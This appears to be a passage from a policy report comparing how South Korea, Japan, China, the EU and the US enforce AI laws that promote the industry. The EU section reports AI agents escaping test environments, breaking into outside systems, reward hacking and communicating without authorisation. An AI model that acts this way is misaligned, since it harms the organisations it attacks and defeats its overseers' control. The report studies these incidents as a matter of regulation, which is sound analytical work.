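MSIT put much more pressure on the company by other means. In May 2025 it told SK Telecom to stop signing up new customers until it had enough replacement SIM cards. This "administrative guidance" had no legal force, but SK Telecom followed it for about seven weeks. In July the ministry concluded that customers should be able to leave without paying cancellation fees, and mentioned a possible correction order under the Telecommunications Business Act. SK Telecom waived the fees and cut its revenue forecast for the year by KRW 800 billion, about six times its record fine. This supports the view that a ministry with a dual mandate has leverage over companies that depend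 on it. It may have less over a foreign AI developer, which doesn't need a Korean phone licence.

MSIT has also been severe when companies failed to invest. In 2018 the three phone companies bought rights to the very fast 28 GHz radio band and agreed to build 15,000 base stations each, but they built only about a tenth of them. Under the Radio Waves Act, the ministry cancelled KT's and LG Uplus's rights in December 2022 and SK Telecom's in 2023. The companies had paid about KRW 620 billion in total for the spectrum. Cancelling their rights was a harsh step for a promotional ministry, but it was defending its promotional goal. The FCC had reasoned similarly when it justified net neutrality as a way to spread broadband.

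Penalties are still rising. An amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act raises the maximum to 10% of total sales for repeated leaks or leaks caused by intent or gross negligence, as The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026) reported in October. At SK Telecom's 2024 sales of about KRW 12.8 trillion, the maximum would be about KRW 1.3 trillion, more than nine times the company's 2025 fine. A bill that followed in late November would raise the cap on fines in the Telecommunications Business Act from 3% to 10% of revenue (The Korea Herald's *Korea eyes tougher telecom fines, reforms IPO rules* (2026)), but it has not passed.

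### Titles, courts and elections as predictors

A law's promotional title predicted very little about regulation in either country. South Korea kept the title while the maximum surcharge for a leak rose from a trivial sum to 3% of revenue, and the United States had both its strictest and its loosest broadband rules under the same preamble.

How courts interpreted a law mattered more than its stated purpose, but court rulings are hard to predict. Courts held that a promotional clause saying "it is the policy" gave the FCC no power, but that one saying "shall encourage" did. The FCC's power also depended on how far judges deferred to agencies, which the Supreme Court changed in 2024. A lawyer reading the Telecommunications Act in 1996 could hardly have predicted either the rulings or the change in deference. In South Korea, the constitution was the decisive text.

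Changes of government predicted the FCC's net neutrality decisions very well but Korean enforcement poorly. A liberal South Korean government introduced the real-name rule and a conservative one extended it. Penalties for data leaks rose under presidents of both camps, usually after a large data theft. Net neutrality divides American politicians over how far the state should control a market, whereas data leaks anger voters of every party. A government may therefore enforce an AI law more steadily if AI safety does not become a partisan issue in that country.

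If the AI Basic Act develops as the Network Act did, its title will stay the same, but lawmakers will raise its KRW 30 million cap on fines after the first serious accident.

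## How have South Korea, Japan and China enforced AI laws written to promote the industry?

By December 2026, South Korea and Japan had announced no fines under their AI laws, while China's internet regulator had acted against thousands of AI products. All three countries' rules include a promotional aim, so that aim can't explain the difference. Japan had announced no fines because its parliament never gave the government the power to impose them. South Korea's parliament did, but the science ministry, MSIT, chose to postpone using it.

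### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The day before, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) announced that it would hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. During that period, it would investigate only in extreme cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation.

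According to Shin & Kim, the pause covers corrective orders as well as fines. MSIT can fine a company for breaking the rules on frontier AI, labelling or high-impact AI only after an investigation and an order, so a company that breaks these rules in 2026 without causing a serious accident faces no fine.

South Korea widened its pause in enforcement as the act's start date approached. MSIT suggested a grace period in September 2025, and the November draft of the decree set at least a year without fines (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). By January, the pause also covered investigations. Companies had pushed hard for a delay. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. One lawmaker wanted to postpone the act until January 2029.

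Min treats MSIT's phrase "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium" as proof that the ministry meant to neutralise the law. The phrase accurately describes the effect on fines, and the January announcement went further. But the phrase is weaker evidence of motive, because a ministry that wanted strict enforcement later might also give companies a year to prepare. The duties have applied since January, so a company that leaves its deepfakes unlabelled is breaking the law even if nobody checks.

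### Questions to the support desk

MSIT set up a support desk to advise companies during the pause. Its experts come from bodies such as the AI Safety Institute and the National Information Society Agency, according to MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026). The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, explains that MSIT runs the desk through the Korea Software Industry Association. An industry association therefore hosts the service that tells companies what a safety law requires.

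The desk keeps its advice confidential and accepts anonymous questions, which probably makes companies more candid. It also means outsiders can't judge whether the answers are lenient, and MSIT can't use an anonymous question to find a company that is breaking the rules.

ETNews (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* that the desk had received 461 online queries by late September, about 13 a week. Of these, 212 were about user notices and labels. A common complaint concerned invisible watermarks. A company that uses one must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content, which removes much of the reason for choosing it. ZDNet Korea had reported at the end of March that weekly queries had fallen to a third of their earlier level. Companies may have understood the rules by then, or they may have realized that no one would check their compliance.

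Another 117 queries were about whether a product counted as high-impact AI. In January, officials told reporters that no service in South Korea qualified, though fully autonomous vehicles might in future (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The criteria exclude systems where a person takes part in the final decision. A bank that has an employee approve each loan the AI recommends is therefore probably outside the rules, however rarely that employee disagrees with the AI. So although South Korea regulated hiring and lending software before the EU, its rules may affect very few companies.

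Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told ETNews that people can reasonably disagree about which effects are "serious", so the test belongs in binding legislation. MSIT is revising its guideline instead. It is aiming for January 2027 and promises to publish by mid-2027 at the latest, according to *정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (Seoul Shinmun, 2026). The grace period could end before companies know what counts as high-impact AI.

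### Has any frontier developer come under the Korean act?

In January 2026 the South Korean government still believed that no model anywhere met the conditions of Article 32, which covers frontier AI. As of November, the press had not reported that MSIT had since found any developer to be covered.

A shortage of large models is unlikely to be the whole reason. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had trained Grok 4 with roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the Korean threshold. Developers rarely publish such figures, so MSIT may not have accepted outside estimates. If it did, these models must have failed another condition. Few people would deny that they use cutting-edge technology, so the remaining condition is that a system be likely to affect fundamental rights widely and seriously. Whether a system meets that condition is a matter of judgement for MSIT, which also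 wants foreign AI companies to invest in South Korea.

Newsis (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'*, compared the Korean threshold with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for outside safety checks each time AI reaches certain levels of capability. Both respond to the worry that safety work is falling behind. But no developer has officially crossed the Korean threshold, so it has not yet led to any checks.

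The grace period will last until at least 22 January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. Ending it would affect some parts of the act much more than others.

| Part of the act | Why there was no enforcement by December 2026 | What ending the grace period would change |
|---|---|---|
| **Notices to users** | Grace period | MSIT could fine companies straight away |
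| **Labels on AI output** | Grace period | MSIT could investigate, order corrections and fine companies that disobey |
| **High-impact AI** | Grace period, and officials saw no service that qualified | Little, unless the new guideline widens the category |
| **Frontier AI** | Grace period, and officials saw no model that qualified | Nothing, unless MSIT changes its view or legislators change the conditions |

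South Korea has not yet enforced its rules on notices and labels. The lack of enforcement for frontier AI is closer to a matter of design, because the conditions in the decree would have left Article 32 unused even without a grace period.

### Amendments in both directions

Most of the changes South Korea has made since January promote AI. The July amendments, which came into force six months after the act, mainly help AI companies sell to public bodies and help people who lack access to AI. In October, 이 (2026) reported in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* that another amendment had passed. It requires state-funded projects to share the training data they produce through a public hub.

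South Korea's plan for 2026 to 2028, the National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and lists "AI regulatory innovation" among its 12 strategic areas. In August the government announced national AI ethics principles, which have no legal force. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) reports that case-based guidance and checklists for companies to fill in themselves will follow.

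At least five of the nine bills in parliament that 안 counted in the summer, however, would add duties or protections. Besides the opposition bill that would let the state designate dangerous models, one from the ruling Democratic Party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Another would make public bodies check an AI system's security before using it. A Progressive Party bill would treat AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Because these bills come from left and right, AI safety doesn't seem to be a partisan issue in South Korea so far. That improves the chances of steady enforcement later, but all nine bills were still at an early stage in August.

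MSIT's own reform may determine which of these ideas become law. In late March, two months after the act took effect, the ministry set up a 50-member group with subgroups for legal scholars, industry and civil society. 이 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that a drafting team began turning the group's discussions into articles in September. Where members disagree sharply, the team may write two versions of an article. MSIT planned to take the reform forward in the fourth quarter.

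The team is also looking at AI agents, where critics have pointed out a gap in the act. In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, argued that the act has no adequate way to assign responsibility or compensate victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (ZDNet Korea (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*).

South Korean authorities have been more active under other laws. In June 2026 ten agencies, including the police, the data protection commission and MSIT, began meeting as a joint body against AI crime such as sexual deepfakes, false advertising and financial fraud, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 범죄 대응 범부처 협의체 출범* (2026). Min predicted in 2025 that meaningful oversight of AI would have to come from privacy law, because the privacy regulator has real powers. The record fine on SK Telecom makes that prediction plausible, though that regulator can do little about a model that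 helps people attack computer networks.

A reader of the purpose clause, which puts rights and dignity first, would have expected at least a few inspections in ten months. MSIT's principle of "minimum necessary regulation" predicted the outcome much better, as did lawmakers' statements to the industry that 80% to 90% of the act was about promotion.

### Is it sensible to start with guidance?

Kim Kyeong-man, the MSIT official in charge of AI policy, defended the approach by admitting that the act was unfinished. "The legislation didn't pass because it's perfect," he told reporters, adding that the country needed a foundation for further discussion. Fining companies for breaking unclear rules is unfair and teaches them little, and the questions to the support desk suggest that these rules were unclear. The EU also had to postpone part of its AI Act because companies and officials weren't ready.

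Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, wants all ministries to build their AI legislation around the Basic Act, arguing that predictable rules would let companies plan and help citizens feel safe (조 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has praised South Korea's first year as a reference for other countries, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. AWS has an interest in light regulation.

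Critics disagree about which part of the law is failing. Civil society groups consider its protections too weak, and the national human rights commission warned that vague wording in the decree would create loopholes. Lee's Stimson Center review recommends enforcing the act in stages with higher fines instead of extending the grace period. ITIF thinks the regulatory part is already too burdensome. It argues that reporting duties take up companies' time without making them more accountable, and weaken the act's otherwise good industrial policy. Both sides more or less agree that the paperwork does little for safety.

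The defence justifies postponing fines better than it justifies postponing investigations. A ministry can inspect companies and publish its findings without fining anyone. By postponing inspections too, MSIT gave up its best chance to learn which companies label their output, which ones have misjudged whether they run high-impact AI, and how much compute the largest developers use. The American crop regulator that lost track of its test fields also lacked basic information, though by accident. If MSIT starts to enforce the act in 2027, it will know little more about compliance than it did a year earlier, apart from what it learned from the questions companies chose to ask.

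### Guidance in Japan

Japan's AI act contains no penalties, so it needs no grace period. The act came fully into force on 1 September 2025, and the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan that December. The plan's best-known target is to raise the share of people who use AI, first to 50% and eventually to 80%. The plan also includes a large expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has only a few dozen staff. The institute tests models and writes guidance but cannot order a company to do anything.

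Japan's government published guidelines under its AI promotion act on 19 December 2025. They ask companies to set up a system for managing AI, explain where their training data comes from, look for ways people might misuse their products, and plan for breakdowns. According to Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), the guidelines also apply to foreign companies that provide AI in Japan, but they don't define "appropriate" AI. Many of the recommendations resemble the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

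Longer guidelines for business, which the communications and industry ministries updated in March 2026 to cover AI agents, are also voluntary.

Clifford Chance sees two reasons for a company to follow the guidelines anyway. After an accident, a court deciding whether directors had failed in their duties would probably look favourably on a company that had followed the guidelines. Companies may also want to avoid the undefined "other necessary measures" in Article 16. But the firm notes that the guidelines don't mention publicly naming companies, although Japanese media expected this when the bill went to parliament. Without publicity, the government's main threat is fairly vague.

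The first test of Japan's AI act came within weeks. At the end of September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator that users quickly used to make clips of well-known anime characters. Japanese ministers asked the company not to infringe copyright, and Masaaki Taira, then the digital minister, suggested that the government could use the act if OpenAI did not voluntarily fix the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised rights holders more control over their characters, so it is hard to tell what the request added. In January 2026 Japanese officials also questioned X about sexualised images made with its chatbot Grok.

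Both cases involved obvious harm and victims who complained loudly. Informal pressure works fairly well in such cases because the company's reputation is already suffering. A model's ability to help someone attack a power grid produces no complaints until someone uses it. Japanese officials would depend on tests that developers agree to in order to detect such an ability beforehand.

The act has no category of frontier or high-impact models, so the government has designated none. In early 2024, a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a law under which the state would have designated the developers of the most powerful models, required them to have outsiders test for weaknesses, and punished violations. The government left all of this out of its bill a year later. Parliament would have to pass new legislation to penalize AI developers, while in South Korea the minister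 only has to let a grace period expire.

Japan's purpose clause, which is about promoting AI, therefore predicted the government's behaviour well. But the same politicians chose both the clause and the lack of powers, so Japan's record doesn't show how a purpose clause influences a regulator that has powers.

### Filings and campaigns in China

China's 2023 measures begin by citing the "healthy development" of generative AI, and the number of approved services suggests that the industry has developed quickly under them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had 302 generative AI services on file at the end of 2024 and 748 a year later. By then, another 435 applications built on models already on file had registered with the CAC's local offices through a simpler procedure.

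These numbers don't show how strict the check is, because the CAC does not publish how many applications it refuses or how long companies wait. The CAC can delay a launch for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up AI services that Apple had developed with Alibaba, and linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States.

Much more enforcement happens after launch, in campaigns. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first stage dealt with services that had skipped the required filing, tools for removing clothes from photographs or cloning voices without consent, and missing labels. By June, the CAC reported, authorities had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. The products included apps, agents and small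 programs that run inside other apps. They outnumbered the services on file at the end of 2025 by more than four to one, so most were probably minor products rather than the leading companies' chatbots.

China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the CAC did not offer a long grace period. In February 2026 it announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts and removed over 540,000 unlabelled items. It also warned the operators of several products from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, including the video editor Jianying, and ordered them to correct their labelling. South Korea has required similar labels since January, and MSIT spent the same months answering questions about the requirement.

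China's revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, combines promotion and control, as the 2023 measures do. A new article supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for better monitoring of AI risks. Other changes raised the maximum fines for network security failures.

In Chinese policy documents, the phrase "healthy development" can support a crackdown as easily as a subsidy, because "healthy" leaves room for officials to remove whatever they consider unhealthy. China's peer-to-peer lenders faced such a crackdown.

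The choice of regulator predicted enforcement better than the law's stated purpose did. The main job of China's CAC is to control what people see online, and it already had staff, local offices and years of practice at removing content when generative AI arrived. South Korea's MSIT had experience funding technology, and Japan's AI headquarters was new.

That background also affects what the CAC looks for. Its published campaign results cover fraud, pornography, rumours and missing labels, but not powerful models that could help with a cyberattack or weapon design. This is expected under the multitask model, since deleted posts and closed accounts are much easier to count than dangers that developers remove before release.

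## How has the EU enforced the AI Act?

By early December 2026 the EU had not fined anyone under the AI Act. The AI Office had sent information requests to more than 30 companies, and the Commission was considering formal proceedings against two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither South Korea nor Japan had used its AI law to make a frontier developer hand over anything. Over the summer, though, EU legislators had postponed the Act's largest group of duties by a year or more.

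### Duties first, powers later

The Act took effect in stages, and its first rules applied before they could be enforced. The bans on practices such as social scoring applied from 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Enforcement of both began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and companies to label deepfakes took effect the same day.

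Model providers therefore had a year in which nobody could punish them, much as Korean companies have now. The EU's legislators wrote that year into the statute, and it ended on schedule, whereas Korea's MSIT chose its own pause and can extend it.

The AI Act's bans applied for 18 months before any authority could properly enforce them. Member states were supposed to appoint authorities and set fines by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Even those that met it had few enforcement powers until August 2026, when the Act's chapter on market surveillance began to apply. By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor any national authority had announced a fine or a formal finding under the bans.

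Authorities have punished some of the same conduct under other laws. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces scraped from the internet, a practice the AI Act now bans. The Commission's inquiry into the chatbot Grok is under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Some companies may have dropped banned products before February 2025, which would be a success for the bans, but nobody has counted the cases.

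Three kinds of authority now enforce the bans. The AI Office handles AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover everything else.

It is unclear how many of the 27 member states have an authority that can do this work. When enforcement began, the Commission warned that it would depend on governments designating authorities properly and giving them enough resources. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that governments compared their experiences of market surveillance and the bans at a meeting on 18 November, so at least some have started. Lawfare notes that dividing enforcement among 27 national authorities slowed the EU's data protection law. Enforcement of the bans could be slowed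 in the same way. The model rules are less likely to be delayed this way because only the Commission enforces them.

### The code of practice

The Act tells providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies that detail. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, academics and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk. These providers promise to write a framework for managing risk, send the AI Office a report on each new model, and report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

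Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

Signing the code is voluntary, and the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code. Signatories get an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, at least until the EU has harmonised standards for models. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. According to Lawfare, the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines and warns other companies to expect more numerous and detailed requests for information. Meta, which did not sign, has the same legal duties as Google, which did, but should expect to spend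 more time explaining how it meets them.

### The first requests for information

Before August 2026, the AI Office could inspect a frontier model only if the developer agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that officials welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model because they could not demand it.

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks of gaining them. It sent the first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that they had been sent that week, which is consistent with Mätzler's date. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge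 of technology, told Euractiv about two sets of questions.

The Commission sent the questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their computers and buildings to stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen left out some developers because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months.

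The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered earlier, informal questions. The companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The document was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler disputes that it was simple, because it was written as if providers had already worked out whether the rules covered their models, written their documentation and appointed a representative in the EU. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Companies must answer, but according to Euractiv, the Commission must send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying.

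There was less enforcement than these numbers suggest, because the AI Office was pursuing most of the companies over a missing form or an unanswered letter. Sending requests takes a regulator little effort, and judging whether the answers are true is much harder. Still, the AI Office now has written answers that companies can be held responsible for. South Korea's support desk, which takes anonymous questions, collects nothing comparable. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers inside AI companies, and for firms that build on other companies' models.

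Virkkunen named recipients only in October. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported her remarks on 9 October to the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. She said the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

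### Agents outside their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Constantin recounts that the agents had escaped from OpenAI's test environment.

OpenAI published a report on the break-in on 26 August and called it a warning shot. Zhang (2026) discusses the case in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models. According to Zhang, outside safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communication between agents during testing in May and let training continue. Zhang also lists misbehaviour that OpenAI admitted in its report, including reward hacking (earning a high score by unintended means) and unauthorised communication. These early signs matter to the legal case because a regulator can more easily fault a company for ignoring signs of a problem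 than for failing to foresee it.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that during cybersecurity tests its Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office later decided the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough and sent formal requests. It is slightly unclear from the reports which requests these were, because the topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match the August questions. By November the Commission was certainly asking about the incidents themselves. Uuk's newsletter lists questions about how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices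 since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 9 October Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The European Commission had specially called that day's meeting of the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control, and the experts warned that many incidents may go unreported.

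Signing the code did not protect either company. The Commission promised signatories extra trust, but that trust evidently ends when a signatory's agents attack someone.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The Act may not apply to either incident. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that this exclusion was very clear, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks legislators never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it would be a stretch to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

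Zhang points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A provider is someone who places such a model on the market, and placing it on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The duties to document a model, evaluate it, report incidents and protect it against attack all depend on these definitions. Read literally, they let a laboratory keep a very dangerous model outside the Act as long as it does not release it.

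The Commission accepts part of this argument. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers there. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. Article 2(8) depends on whether the developer has placed the model on the market, and damage to a company that trades in the EU is a different thing. The Commission has better arguments in the text:

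- Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.
- A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, excuses models that a company uses purely internally, but only where people's rights are not affected.
- The Commission's guidelines from 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, well before release.

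Article 55 helps the Commission most if the companies went on to sell the same models, or close descendants of them, in the EU. The Commission could then argue that the risk assessment for the product should have covered problems during its development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources took a similar view, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 2(8) would protect a company much less if the model was already on sale when the company tested it. The Commission's case looks weak if the model never goes on sale.

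The companies could also object to a fine because the break-ins, which became public in July, happened before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. The Commission would probably answer that the duties had applied since August 2025 and that it is looking at practices that continued into the autumn.

The code's safety chapter is clearer than the Act because its opening principles cover development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have broken a promise without breaking the law, and only the law carries fines.

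A court deciding the question would have to consider the Act's stated purpose directly, which no court has yet done with any of the AI laws. In its 2018 ruling on gene-edited crops, the Court of Justice read an exemption narrowly to protect the law's aim, which favours the Commission. But the AI Act's aims include innovation, and the recital behind the research exemption also cites innovation and scientific freedom, so the definitions will probably matter more than the stated purpose.

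If the companies win, the Act would have a serious gap, because it would not cover the most capable models during the months when hardly anyone outside the laboratory knows they exist. Some American states have started to close the equivalent gap. Zhang notes that Illinois's AI safety law explicitly regulates development, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

### What would follow the requests

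A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Information request** (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | More than 30 companies |
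| **Evaluation** (Article 92) | Test a model, with outside experts and access to source code | None announced |
| **Measures** (Article 93) | Require fixes; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| **Fine** (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover | None |

Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which came into force on 10 August. Under these rules, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, lets it see the file and considers its written reply before deciding on a fine.

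Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a rough idea of how long an AI Act case could take. The Commission opened its first DSA case in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that speed, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, when the models involved would be long out of date. Binding commitments from a company could end a case sooner. According to Lawfare, the early DSA cases probably had an effect well before any fine, because platforms that had treated compliance as a formality took it more seriously. That may be right, but nobody has shown how large the effect was.

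The AI Office has fewer people than the DSA team. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that another 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. If all 38 joined the 40, the total would be 78, or between two and three people for each company that received a request. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

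In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups also asked the Commission to use every step in the table if necessary. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and that officials need their own means of checking claims about compute and test results. The second demand is probably more useful, because a fine for a bad risk assessment is hard to defend in court if the regulator has seen only the company's account of the tests.

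### The omnibus

While the AI Office was preparing to use its powers, legislators were delaying other parts of the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026.

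The omnibus delayed the duties for uses such as hiring and lending from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies had asked for longer delays. The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

There is a reasonable case for the delay, because the technical standards were late and companies can't easily comply with a requirement when nobody has specified how to measure compliance. The Commission is still writing some of the tools. In November it asked for comments on a draft template for assessing how a high-risk system affects people's rights, which some users of these systems must do from December 2027. The argument for delay did not apply to models, which already had a code of practice.

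The costs also fall on different companies. Banks, employers and manufacturers all over Europe would have had to meet the high-risk duties in 2026, and governments and members of the European Parliament listen to them. The systemic-risk duties apply to a handful of developers, most of them American or Chinese. This difference would explain the outcome as well as readiness does, and we can't tell from the omnibus which explanation is right. Mistral, a French developer, asked for relief from the model rules and didn't get it, which is some evidence against a purely protectionist explanation.

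The omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. It made the AI Office responsible for systems that a company builds on its own model. While the proposal was still under negotiation, Lawfare warned that this would stretch a small staff further. The omnibus also banned AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed this ban. Legislators added it after Grok users had produced sexualised pictures of real people on a large scale.

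Industry pressure weakened some parts of the Act more than others. Companies won more time to comply with duties that benefit many people slightly, such as by lowering the chance that hiring software rejects someone unfairly. They did not stop a new ban on a harm with identifiable and very angry victims. The Act's stated aims are the same for both sets of rules, so they can't explain the difference. The pattern fits the idea that regulators and legislators respond to harms people can see and complain about.

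On that view, the model rules may have survived partly because the break-ins became public just before the AI Office's powers began, when a postponement would have looked reckless.

The ban on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. The AI Office will enforce it against chatbots like Grok, where one company makes both the model and the product. Many apps that undress people in photographs run on a model that someone else published, so national authorities will enforce the ban against them.

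## What did the US government do with frontier models after promising not to license them?

In June 2026 the US government forced a developer to withdraw two frontier models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. The Commerce Department forced the withdrawal under an export law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind. The European Commission also has the power to force a developer to withdraw a model, but has never used it.

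### A policy of removing burdens

The United States has no general federal statute on AI safety, so the government's stated aims for AI are mostly in presidential orders. In January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. That ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect safety-test results from the developers of powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind a Biden-era rule on exporting advanced chips and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

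The policy began to shift in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May but postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness. The final order cut the government's proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

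Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It opens with a purpose clause that credits American success to talent and to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then mentions "new national security considerations". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Public release could come well after the 30 days, because the trusted partners get access first.

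The licensing promise in section 3(c) is narrow. It bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models, but it does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law. Section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have. Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that relied on the promise could not sue over it.

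### Eighteen days without Fable

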